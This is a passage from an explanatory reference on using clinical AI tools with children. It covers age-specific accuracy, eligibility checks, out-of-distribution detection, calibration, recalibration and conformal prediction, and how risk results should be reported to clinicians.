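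Three radiologists judged the same nodules. By overall impression, they averaged a specificity of 80% but found only 58% of the cancers, compared with 87.5% for the algorithm. When they used a standard scoring system designed for adults, they found 85% of the cancers with a specificity of 51%. The algorithm was slightly worse than this manual scoring system, and the study's conclusion was that either might help doctors decide whom to biopsy. The result does not hold for thyroid software in general. Laborie and colleagues also cover Ha's 2025 test of another adult-trained program, AI-Thyroid, which had specificities of about 80% to 92% in patients with a mean age of 15.5.

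Results for separate age bands are more useful to a clinic than one figure for all children. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program for adult chest X-rays, with its adult settings on 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a German hospital. The program is cleared in Europe for patients aged 14 and over.

| Age | Children | Sensitivity | Specificity |
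|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 509 | 88.1% | 74.0% |
| 7 to 14 | 449 | 86.2% | 90.3% |

The program found disease about equally well in both groups, but it gave false alarms for 26% of the younger children without disease and 10% of the older ones. The researchers, one of whom works for Lunit, suggest that it sometimes mistook the thymus for an enlarged heart or a mass. The thymus is a gland behind the breastbone that is large in early childhood and shrinks later.

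The study left out children under two because their anatomy is so different. An earlier Korean study of the same program, by Shin and colleagues, included them. Its accuracy over all ages was 87.5%, compared with the 97–99% that the maker reports for adults, and 81.5% of the wrong results came from children aged two or younger. When the researchers excluded those children and ignored the program's findings on heart size, accuracy rose to 96.9% without any change to the algorithm. However, with this restriction, the youngest children get no result from the program.

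Fracture software can mistake a child's growth plates, the strips of cartilage where bones lengthen, for cracks on an X-ray. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 83%, with growth plates causing more than half of the false alarms. Sensitivity also varies by body part, so checking a child's age is not enough. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* compared three products in 3,013 patients aged 2 to 17. Their sensitivity was at least 88% for the forearm and lower leg, but as low as 73% for the elbow.

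### Fixed eligibility rules

A tool should check each child before giving a result, starting with the easiest and most certain test. Software can compare a date of birth with an age range before anyone has taken an image or filled in a questionnaire. It can check weight, body part and scanner type the same way. Weight or stage of development may suit some tools better than age, which Zapotoczny and colleagues, in their study of high-risk devices, call an imprecise proxy for physical and neurological change.

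Canvas Dx, the autism aid, shows what a fuller set of rules looks like. Besides its age limits, it carries the FDA's warning about the conditions that kept children out of the main study. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid* gives the list:

- suspected hallucinations, or a diagnosis of childhood-onset schizophrenia
- known deafness or blindness
- a physical impairment that affects use of the hands
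- major dysmorphic features (marked differences in the shape of the face or body), or exposure before birth to something that harms development, such as alcohol
- a genetic condition such as Rett syndrome or fragile X
- microcephaly, an unusually small head
- epilepsy or seizures
- known or suspected neglect
- a brain malformation or injury that needed surgery or long-term medication

The warning doesn't forbid use in such children, although Innolitics' summary calls the conditions contraindications. A designer has to decide whether each rule should block the result or only warn the clinician. Blocking makes sense for age, since a date of birth is rarely in doubt. For the medical conditions, the software depends on someone answering a question correctly, and it should accept "don't know" and treat it differently from "no".

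The difference matters because the list covers mainly what people already know about the child. For example, the study excluded children with a suspected genetic condition, but the warning mentions only a history or diagnosis of one. A toddler awaiting genetic test results would not be ruled out by the warning, though the study would have excluded him. Similarly, a two-year-old whose deafness nobody has noticed has no "known deafness", so a clinician who relies on the list without arranging a hearing test will treat that child as eligible.

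### Input quality

The next check is whether the data are good enough to analyse. Agarwal and colleagues excluded 42 of their 1,000 X-rays because the child had moved or turned too far, part of the chest was missing from the image, or the quality was otherwise poor. People did this by eye before the program analysed any images. A clinic that sends every image straight to the software shouldn't expect the published accuracy unless a radiographer or another program does the same sorting.

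A tool's design can limit how well it works on some images. One commercial lung-nodule program found 39% of the nodules in adolescents on CT slices 1 mm thick, but only 26% on 3 mm slices. When researchers left out nodules smaller than the software was built to find, it detected 68% on the 1 mm slices. The patient's position can matter more than age. A program that outlines organs for radiotherapy planning did about equally well in adults and children who lay face up with their heads straight. In patients of any age who lay face down or at an angle, it missed some organs almost completely.

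A tool should give different messages for a poor-quality input and for a child outside its tested population. A radiographer can retake a blurred X-ray, but retaking a one-year-old's X-ray for a tool tested only on children aged two and over exposes the child to more radiation without making the tool suitable.

### Statistical detection of unfamiliar inputs

No list of rules can cover every case, so some tools also measure how closely a new input resembles the data they were trained on, which is called out-of-distribution detection. One widely used measure is the Mahalanobis distance. *A noise-robust classification method for cryo-ET subtomograms with out-of-distribution detection* gives the calculation for electron-microscope images, and it is the same for X-rays.

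The neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which form a vector *z*. During development, the makers calculate the average vector *μ* for each class *c*, such as normal hearts and enlarged hearts. They also calculate a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much the features vary within the classes and how they vary together. The distance of a new image from class *c* is

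d_c(z) = √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

The software takes the smallest of these distances, D(z) = min over c of d_c(z), and compares it with a threshold τ. If D(z) exceeds τ, the software treats the image as unfamiliar and should abstain.

An invented example with a single class and two features shows why the covariance matters. The features are height and weight in children of the same age, with a correlation of 0.8. One child is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both. Another is 1.5 above average in height and 1.5 below in weight. Neither child's height or weight is unusual on its own, but the second child's combination is, because tall children are seldom light. The formula gives a distance of 1.6 for the first child and 4.7 for the second. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of children lie within a distance of 2.45, so a threshold set there would flag only the second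 child.

Real image features rarely follow a normal distribution this closely, so developers usually set τ from data. They run the tool on familiar images it was not trained on, and might choose the value that lets 95% of them through. The tool would then reject the other 5%, so in a clinic with 1,000 eligible children a year, about 50 would get no result although nothing was wrong with their data. A looser threshold would reject fewer of these children but let more unfamiliar images through. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* points out that some alternatives, such as cosine similarity, make no assumption about how the features are distributed.

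Published results can make the problem look easier than it is. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray system whose developers set their thresholds on 400 familiar images, then tested it on 400 chest X-rays and 400 X-rays of bones from other parts of the body. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups better than the other measures, and a rule that combined several measures caught every bone X-ray. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* reports that a different method was 97.5% accurate in picking out chest X-rays taken from the side. A frontal chest X-ray of a three-year-old differs much less from an adult's than a bone X-ray or a side view does, so neither result shows that a tool would detect the difference.

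### Familiar data that the tool misreads

A statistical check can work as designed and still fail, because it measures resemblance to the training data and a child may closely resemble the wrong adults. Erdman and colleagues' X-ray models wrongly identified enlarged hearts in healthy young children. The researchers didn't run a distance check, but one might have accepted these children's X-rays if they looked like those of adults with enlarged hearts.

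Suppose the software uses only one feature, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. In the training data, this ratio averages 0.44 in normal adults and 0.58 in adults with enlarged hearts, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in each group. A healthy toddler has a ratio of 0.55, which is 2.75 standard deviations from the average for normal adults but only 0.75 from the average for adults with enlarged hearts. If the software rejects only cases more than 2 standard deviations from both averages, it accepts the toddler and reports an enlarged heart. Lowering the threshold to 1 would still let the toddler through, and would reject many adults. A rule that excluded children by date of birth would have prevented the error.

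A real network uses hundreds or thousands of features, and some may carry information about a child's age from the ribs or the shape of the chest, so the check might flag the toddler. But this needs testing on healthy children of each age before anyone relies on it, because training a network to recognise heart disease doesn't necessarily preserve information about age.

The child may also have an illness for which the tool has no category. Agarwal and colleagues show the X-ray of a four-year-old with a malformation of the blood and lymph vessels in the chest wall. The program marked the right area but labelled it as fluid around the lung and consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material. In a ten-year-old with a history of bone cancer in a rib, it again marked the right area but labelled it as consolidation, scarring and a nodule. These alerts could still help a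 radiologist who looked at the marked area, but a clinician who read only the labels would start investigating the lungs.

Questionnaires are open to the same error. A deaf toddler and an autistic toddler may both fail to turn when someone calls their name. If their parents choose the same answer, the software receives identical data, and no measure of distance can separate the two children. Canvas Dx therefore needs a rule about deafness from outside the questionnaire.

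### Remedies

More data from children would address the cause. In one of the studies that Laborie and colleagues review, an adult-trained model outlined organs on CT scans with overlap scores of 0.07 to 0.65 in children up to two, where 1 means a perfect match with an expert's outline. Models trained with children's scans scored at least 0.78 in every age group. Another study, of lung outlines on X-rays, suggests that data are most needed from children under two. Training on children's X-rays made a large difference in that group, but from two upwards adult data did about as well. This result is tentative because the test sets contained only 11 to 17 children per age group. Improving a tool for children need not make it much worse for adults. When researchers retrained a brain-scan model on a mixture of ages, its score in adults fell only from 0.715 to 0.704.

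Data on children are scarce and come from few sources. Erdman and colleagues found that one collection, made for estimating bone age from the hand, provided 70% of the public X-ray images of children, and that one dataset provided all the public retinal images of children. Eight collections that repackaged other public data had access to patients' ages but left them out. Keeping the ages would have taken almost no work, and without them nobody can use these collections to check how a model performs by age.

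Synthetic data, meaning artificial images or records that a model generates, could fill some gaps. A generator could produce more examples of a rare fracture at ages where real ones are scarce, or vary the contrast and position of existing images. But the generator is also trained on data from real children. If that data covers only 20 toddlers, a thousand synthetic toddlers will mostly recombine those 20, including whatever was unusual about the hospital they came from. Synthetic cases may be worth trying in training, but they shouldn't count as evidence that a tool works, because if the tool and the generator both misrepresent a toddler's chest in the same way, the test won't reveal the error.

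Local validation means testing a tool on a clinic's own patients before relying on it. It is much better at revealing false alarms than missed cases of rare conditions. If a program flags 26 of 100 children without disease, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 35%, which is enough to rule out the 10% false-alarm rate that Agarwal and colleagues found in older children. But their 958 X-rays included only two children with a collapsed lung. The program found both, but two cases are far too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

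A clinic can also use its own results to adjust a tool's cut-off. Lunit's program gives each finding a score from 0 to 100 and counts 15 or more as positive. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that 44.5 would have been a better cut-off for their patients in Germany. False alarms would have fallen from 134 to about 58, and missed cases would have risen from 25 to 40. They chose and tested this cut-off on the same children, so it would probably perform a little worse in another group. Shin and colleagues, using the same program in Korea, found cut-offs below 15, including 6 for fluid around the lungs. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the German cut-off covers any finding and the Korean ones cover single findings. Still, a hospital that copied either study's cut-offs without testing them could easily make its own results worse. Adjustment also has limits. In the Korean children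 aged two or younger, it raised the program's sensitivity for a collapsed lung only from 50% to 60%.

A tool trained on children still needs local testing. Yesil (2026), in *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test*, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of 1,321 children with pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* at two hospitals in Nanjing, China. Despite the headline, the model predicts liver injury in children who already have this pneumonia, using their age and five blood measurements. Of the 1,321 children, 55 developed liver injury.

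The study measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child with liver injury than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.914 in the children used for training, 0.829 in others from the same hospital and 0.755 in 640 children from a second hospital. The last two figures are the fair comparison, because any model looks good on the cases it learned from. Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting to regional practice or to one laboratory's baseline values. That is plausible, and a statistical check might not flag a blood result from another laboratory as unusual. But if liver injury was as common at the second hospital as overall, only about 27 children there had it. A rough 95% interval for the AUC there would then run from 0.65 to 0.86, so chance could explain the whole drop. The researchers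 have already put the model into a web application for use at the point of care, which seems early on this evidence.

Mandatory labels would cost less than any of this, and the case for them is strong. Zapotoczny and colleagues want the FDA to record ages in standard data fields, and to require or strongly encourage makers of all-ages devices to report results in children. Baylor College of Medicine supports disclosure but warns that a company that must declare whether its product is for children may simply print "not indicated for pediatric use" if it gets no help with the cost of testing. That would explicitly exclude children who had previously been overlooked. Baylor therefore wants disclosure to come with easier validation, including smaller samples and evidence from routine care, and with incentives like those for drugs that treat rare diseases.

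Baylor also suggests that the FDA adds to the problem by reviewing children's devices more slowly. The median review took 162 days for devices with specific child ages and 134 days for the rest. That gap may partly reflect the type of product. Radiology devices, which the FDA reviews faster than neurology or cardiology devices, make up 43% of the devices for children but 76% of the whole list. Four extra weeks are also unlikely to deter a company as much as the cost of finding enough children to test.

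An explicit exclusion would be better than no statement, since a clinic could programme it as a fixed rule. The most useful requirement would be a table showing how many children of each age the maker tested and how the tool performed in them. A company that tested none would have to report zero for every age, so a doctor considering off-label use would at least know that the maker had no test results for children.

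## Calculating and reporting confidence

Once a child has passed the checks on eligibility and input quality, many tools report a confidence figure with the result. A paediatrician who reads "pneumonia, 80%" will probably assume that 80 of every 100 such children have pneumonia. That assumption is safe only if someone has compared the tool's figures with the eventual diagnoses of similar children.

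### From score to probability

A neural network that chooses between diagnoses usually ends by calculating a number *z* for each one, which can be of any size. A function called softmax converts these into positive values that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a network's outputs are 2 for pneumonia, 1 for bronchiolitis and 0 for asthma, softmax gives pneumonia 67%. Doubling the outputs to 4, 2 and 0 would keep the order the same but raise pneumonia to 87%. The formula does not tie either figure to how often such children have pneumonia. Training pushes the values towards the truth, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that sparse or biased data and the network's design can still leave them unreliable.

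Programs that write their answers as text have a further problem, because they calculate the probability of the next fragment of text, not of the diagnosis. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained two versions of a medical image model on the same images, one that wrote its answer and one that scored each item on a fixed list of options. Their accuracy was similar, but the mismatch between confidence and correctness was 9 to 126 times smaller in the scoring version for three of the four kinds of task. The format may not explain the whole difference, since the scoring version also received more detailed feedback in training.

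### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match the actual frequency of a condition. If a well-calibrated tool gives each child in a large group a 70% probability of having the condition, about 70% of them have it.

The usual check is a reliability diagram. Researchers sort the children by stated probability and divide them into groups, often ten. For each group they plot the average stated probability along the bottom and the share who had the condition up the side. A perfectly calibrated tool produces points on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the tool overstates the risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

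ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_b − o_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of children in group *b*, *N* is the total number of children, *p_b* is the group's average stated probability and *o_b* is the share of the group who had the condition. An ECE of 0.05 means *p_b* and *o_b* differ by five percentage points on average.

The ECE is convenient for comparing tools but easy to over-interpret. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that the ECE depends on how researchers define the groups, and that a single summary can't show whether a tool overestimates some risks and underestimates others. They recommend the diagram itself, with confidence intervals. Small groups also produce gaps by chance. If ten children each have a true risk of 20% and the tool states exactly that, the observed share will still differ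 from 20% by about ten percentage points on average.

A tool can rank children well while its probabilities are badly wrong. The AUC, which the previous section used for the liver-injury model, depends only on whether sick children score higher than healthy ones. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from a model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged. A child with a 90% risk would then appear to have a 0.9% risk, and a doctor would send the child home. A tool can also be well calibrated but useless for telling children apart, as when 20% of a clinic's patients have a condition and the tool gives every child a 20% risk.

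Developers often leave out calibration. *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnosis, Risk Stratification, and Prognosis of Neuroblastoma*, a review of models for a childhood cancer, found calibration for only 18 models, about a third.

### Good on average, wrong for infants

Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration in a small age group. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 children a 70% probability of some infection and another 1,000 a 10% probability, and one in ten of the children is an infant.

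| Stated probability | Group | Children | Had the infection | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Infants | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 70% | Older children | 900 | 655 | 73% |
| 70% | All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 10% | Infants | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 10% | Older children | 900 | 75 | 8% |
| 10% | All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

For all 2,000 children the ECE is zero. For the infants alone it is 0.20, the average of a 25-point gap and a 15-point gap. The tool is overconfident for infants, because its high probabilities are too high and its low ones too low. The low ones are probably more dangerous, since a doctor might reasonably send home a child with a 10% risk but not one with a 25% risk.

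Smart Triage is a model that helps hospitals in Uganda and Kenya decide which sick children to see first. It uses nine items, including age, heart rate, temperature and parental concern. In *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group*, Zhang, Wiens and colleagues (2024) tested it at five new hospitals on 11,595 children under five, including 404 less than a month old. They counted how many needed a hospital stay of at least a day, returned for admission within 48 hours, or died.

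The model classes a child as non-urgent if it puts the risk at 8% or less. Of all the under-fives in that class, 2.5% had one of these outcomes, but among the newborns the figure was 19% (34 of 182). The newborns had little effect on the overall figure because they made up only 3.5% of the children.

Zhang and colleagues also report the calibration slope. To calculate it, statisticians convert each stated probability *p* to its log odds, logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and fit a line:

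logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(stated risk)

A perfectly calibrated tool has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme. The slope was 0.78 for all the under-fives and 0.42 for the newborns. With a slope of 0.42 and an intercept of 0, a stated risk of 90% would correspond to a real risk of 72%, and a stated risk of 10% to a real risk of 28%.

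Van Calster and colleagues call it practically unachievable for a tool's confidence to be accurate for every combination of patient characteristics. But a maker can choose important groups in advance and draw a reliability diagram for each. For a children's tool, the first groups should be age bands.

### What a change of setting does

The first section of this reference showed how a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity loses predictive value when few of the tested children have the condition. The formula, with *p* as the share who have it, is

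PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

| Share with the condition | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 2% | 16% | 99.8% |

A hospital clinic might see the first of these rates, and a family doctor might see the last. If the maker prints "79% of positive results are correct" in the instructions, that figure will badly mislead the family doctor.

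A probability for an individual child has the same problem. Suppose a tool was developed where 30% of children had a disease, and it gives a 60% probability to a child at a clinic where only 2% have it. If the disease looks the same in both places, the clinic can correct for the difference by multiplying the child's odds by the ratio of the clinic's background odds to those where the tool was developed. The child's stated odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The background odds are 0.02/0.98 at the clinic and 0.3/0.7 where the tool was developed, a ratio of 0.048. The corrected odds are 0.071, a probability of about 7%.

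Bos, De Burghgraeve and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models for serious infections in children*, measured this effect in Belgium by applying models built in emergency departments to 8,211 acutely ill children, most of whom had gone to general practitioners or community paediatricians. Only 3.4% of the children had a serious bacterial infection.

Feverkidstool estimates a child's risk of pneumonia and of other serious bacterial infections from ten clinical items and a blood test. In a Belgian study, it ranked children by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 for pneumonia and 0.74 for the other infections. Its probabilities for pneumonia were also well calibrated, with a slope of 1.01. For the other infections, however, the calibration intercept was −2.76. If this was calculated in the usual way, with the slope held at 1, the stated odds were about 16 times too high on average.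 Part of this overestimate arose because the study counted an infection as serious only if the child spent more than 24 hours in hospital, whereas Feverkidstool's developers had also counted children treated at home.

Other childhood models have performed just as badly on new patients. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a tool for predicting enlarged heart arteries in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The tool systematically overestimated the risk at a second hospital. *Diagnostic prediction models for bacterial meningitis in children* reports a test of 23 models on 450 children with a suspected brain infection. All of them overestimated or underestimated the risk by enough to matter.

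In some tools, the clinic enters its own background rate. *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis* describes Kaiser Permanente's calculator for sepsis in newborns, which uses the local incidence, the mother's risk factors and the baby's condition to estimate the risk per 1,000 births. The incidence entered can change a baby's treatment. *Antibiotic Management for Early-Onset Sepsis in Neonates* describes a study of 8,856 births in which seven babies had bacteria in the blood. When researchers raised the entered incidence from 0.5 to 0.8 per 1,000, the calculator's recommendation changed from laboratory tests to antibiotics for two of the seven babies and from observation to tests for one. But 0.8 per 1,000 was the rate among those same births, which nobody could have known in advance.

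There is even some doubt about whether a hospital should enter its true rate. *Real-world use of Serial Clinical Observation in culture-proven early-onset sepsis* cites a suggestion that the calculator performs best with the incidence from the data used to develop it. Local estimates are also unstable, because these infections are so rare that two extra cases in a year could double the estimated rate.

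### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a tool's probabilities to match local results. The commonest method, called logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, uses the same line as the calibration slope. The clinic estimates *a* and *b* from its own patients and then converts each new probability:

logit(new probability) = a + b × logit(old probability)

Changing only *a* raises or lowers all the risks, which suits a clinic where the disease is simply rarer. Changing *b* as well makes the probabilities more or less extreme. As long as *b* is positive, neither change alters how the children rank by risk, so recalibration can't help a tool that ranks them badly.

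Smart Triage had that problem in newborns. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the intercept and then the slope, which corrected the calibration but did little to improve the ranking. They then re-estimated the weights of all nine items using only newborns, and the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.83. They tested the new model by cross-validation on the same 483 newborns, so it still needs testing on others. Bos and colleagues re-estimated their models' weights too, after which most of the probabilities matched the local results. The exception was bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), which had a calibration slope of only 0.34 after the update. The study included just seven cases of sepsis or bacteraemia.

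The local data must include a confirmed diagnosis for each child, including those with low scores. If a clinic investigates only the children whom the tool flags, it can't tell how many of the others were ill. The Kawasaki researchers calculated that they needed at least 330 patients, 33 of them with enlarged arteries, to test their model at a new hospital. The number varies between models, but to find 33 cases, a clinic where 2% of children have the condition would need about 1,650 patients. If a tenth of its patients were infants, it would need ten times as many to test the model separately on infants.

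### The Malawi pneumonia model

Recalibration in one group can fail to carry over to another, as a recent pneumonia model illustrates. *Prediction of hospitalisation in young children with pneumonia in Malawi* (Staunton, Makrooni and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, 2026) describes a model to help primary care workers identify which children aged 2 to 59 months would need hospital care within seven days. The researchers trained it on 2,053 children seen at nine health centres in 2022 and 2023, recalibrated it on part of that group, and then tested it on 456 children seen at two centres in 2016.

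| | Training group (cross-validation) | Test group |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.35 | −0.32 |
| Calibration slope | 1.11 | 1.13 |

The ranking was still good, and much better than that of the World Health Organization's severity criteria, which had an AUC of 0.64 in the test group. The probabilities were less reliable. On the researchers' fitted line, a stated 25% corresponded to a real risk of about 17%, a stated 50% to 42%, and a stated 90% to 90%.

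These figures make the errors look smaller than the ECE does. The fitted line stays within about nine percentage points of the stated probability, but an ECE of 0.16 means an average gap of 16 points. A smooth line can average out errors in opposite directions, and chance can widen the gaps in small groups. Only 55 of the 456 children were admitted to hospital, so it is hard to tell how much each effect contributed to the difference.

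Missing information also affected the probabilities. The researchers filled gaps in the records with values from similar children. When they trained and tested a version on complete records only, its intercept in the test group was 0.75 and its slope 1.22, so a stated 25% would correspond to a real risk of about 36%. This estimate is imprecise because only 104 children in the test group had complete records. Still, the model overstated the risk when gaps were filled, while the complete-records version understated it, which is a good reason to tell a health worker when an input is missing.

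The main results give calibration for all ages together, although 161 of the children in the test group were in their first year. Only one child in the two groups died, so the model in effect predicts hospital admission, which depends on the health worker and the family as well as the illness. Labelling its output "25% risk of severe pneumonia" would therefore be wrong.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

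Conformal prediction gives a set of diagnoses in place of a single probability, and it constructs the sets so that they contain the true diagnosis at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. It works with any model that scores the options. Hullman and colleagues describe the usual version, which has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* children whose diagnoses are known and whom the developers did not use to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
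2. For each of them, calculate how poorly the model did on the true diagnosis: *s* = 1 − (the model's score for the true diagnosis).
3. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.10. Sort the values of *s* from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold λ.
4. For a new child, include every diagnosis for which 1 − (the model's score) is no greater than λ.

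With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.82, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.18. If the model gives a breathless toddler scores of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for bronchiolitis, 0.10 for asthma and 0.05 for an inhaled object, the set is pneumonia and bronchiolitis. A child with a score of 0.90 for pneumonia would get a set containing only pneumonia.

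The guarantee requires the new child and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that all 100 children were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new child's value of *s* is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no greater than the threshold, so the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's scores are not probabilities or the model is poor, although a poor model produces larger sets.

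The 90% is an average over many children and many possible groups of calibration cases. With one particular group of 99 cases, the real long-run rate would usually be between 83% and 95%. With 999, it would usually be between about 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases, inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few.

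The rate also does not apply to an individual set. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a set containing diseases B and D as meaning that the disease is one of the two with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues call this reading a mistake and compare it to the common misreading of confidence intervals. For the toddler above, the chance that the set contains the right diagnosis may be well above or below 90%, depending on how hard such cases are.

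### Why the guarantee can fail a child

Prediction sets that contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients overall can do so much less often for a small group. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a skin tool whose patients are 95% white and 5% black. The sets could contain the true diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of black patients, and the overall rate would still be just over 90%. The same arithmetic would apply if infants made up 5% of a clinic's patients. In the paper's test on seven skin conditions, the sets contained the true diagnosis more often than the target rate for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma.

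How often coverage falls short in subgroups seems to vary a lot. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of the course of Alzheimer's disease and found that the standard conformal method fell short in 44% of high-risk subgroups. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) found coverage of at least 90% in every subgroup it examined. Both papers studied adults, so a children's tool needs its own check.

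One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each age band. The Alzheimer's study restored the missing coverage this way, widening the predictions mainly for the patients who needed it. But each band needs its own calibration cases. If the target is 90% coverage, a band with fewer than nine cases has no usable threshold, so the method has to include every diagnosis. Even with 50 infants, the actual coverage would be quite uncertain. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that methods which protect small groups often produce much larger sets, and a doctor gains little from a set that lists nearly every diagnosis.

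The guarantee also fails at a new hospital, because its patients are not interchangeable with the calibration cases. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports that the rate fell from 90% to 84% on skin images from another source. A change in which diseases are common can have the same effect, even with identical equipment. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied a tumour detector to tissue images from other clinics, the rate fell below its target. Recalculating the threshold with 1,000 local images restored the rate.

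In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) put five kidney-disease models through a much harsher test. In the original data, 62.5% of patients had the disease, and the models' sets of possible answers contained the right one 80% to 98% of the time. Among 97 patients from another hospital, 23.7% had the disease and seven of the 24 inputs were missing. There, the sets contained the right answer only 21% to 25% of the time, yet they did not grow larger to reflect the added uncertainty. One model gave a single answer for every patient and was right for 23.7% of them, the same as the share with the disease, so it had probably labelled everyone as ill. Few hospitals would run a tool with so many inputs missing, but the result shows that a small set is not evidence that the tool suits the patient.

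Sets are also less useful when there are only two possible answers, such as disease present or absent, because a set that contains both is always correct but gives the doctor no information. Mehrtens and colleagues add that the guarantee doesn't cover single-answer sets on their own, so a clinic can't assume that 90% of those are right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of retinal disease, points out that conformal prediction doesn't change the underlying probabilities. A tool that displays both a set and a percentage still needs its percentages calibrated.

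### What the report should show

A result that reads "High risk of pneumonia (0.82)" leaves out most of what a doctor needs. An invented alternative might read:

> This patient's estimated chance of pneumonia is 18%, or about 18 in 100 similar children. The comparison group was 640 children aged 1 to 4 with fever and cough at family practices, of whom 6% had pneumonia. The patient is 14 months old. The patient's oxygen level is missing. The estimate would be 12% with a normal oxygen level and 35% with a low one.

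The comparison group shows a hospital doctor that the figure comes from family practices, where pneumonia is less common. The age band should be the one in which the maker checked calibration, because a group of "children aged 0 to 17" may contain very few babies. Two estimates for a missing input are more useful than a general warning because they show whether measuring the oxygen level could change the decision.

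Designers can express the result itself in several ways:

| Format | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Category ("high risk") | Whether the score passed the maker's threshold | Hides the threshold and how close the child was to it |
| Raw score from 0 to 100 | How the child ranks against others | Looks like a percentage |
| Calibrated probability | How often similar children have the condition | Misleads if the setting or age group differs |
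| Conformal set | Which diagnoses remain at the chosen average rate | Doesn't show which member is likelier |

A risk category is quick to read, but its cutoff reflects a judgement about harm that the doctor may not share. Van Calster and colleagues explain that acting at a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. A doctor in a village three hours from the nearest hospital might want to act at 5%. The doctor can do that with a calibrated probability, but not with a category that has a 10% cutoff, because "low risk" could mean 1% or 9%.

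Evidence on how well people use these formats is limited. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that prediction sets help people make better decisions, and that well-designed sets are shorter on average than fixed-length lists with the same coverage. Hullman and colleagues are more doubtful about their value, because a set doesn't tell the reader how to choose among its members. In theory, sets are best for someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome, so they may suit an emergency doctor better than one deciding on a routine referral. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the opinions of several experts and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

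The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the software was. In one, this information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the software reported high certainty, possibly because of automation bias. This makes overconfident results for infants more worrying, since clinicians may be more easily persuaded by a wrong result reported with 95% certainty than by one reported with 60%. In the other study, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

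In experiments on AI displays, trust ratings are a poor measure of clinicians' understanding. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a test with simulated strep throat cases. On average, clinicians rated their trust in a familiar scoring system at 4.95, in an AI display with performance figures at 4.65, and in an AI display showing how much each symptom contributed at 4.62. The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether either display helped clinicians notice a mistake.

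On this evidence, the best default for a tool that looks for one condition is to report a calibrated probability with its comparison group. The tool can also report a category if it shows the threshold. Makers should then test the wording on the people who will read it. For example, they could give family doctors and parents reports on infants, some of them deliberately wrong, and ask how many of 100 similar infants have the condition.

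## Presenting closest matches and lists of possible diagnoses

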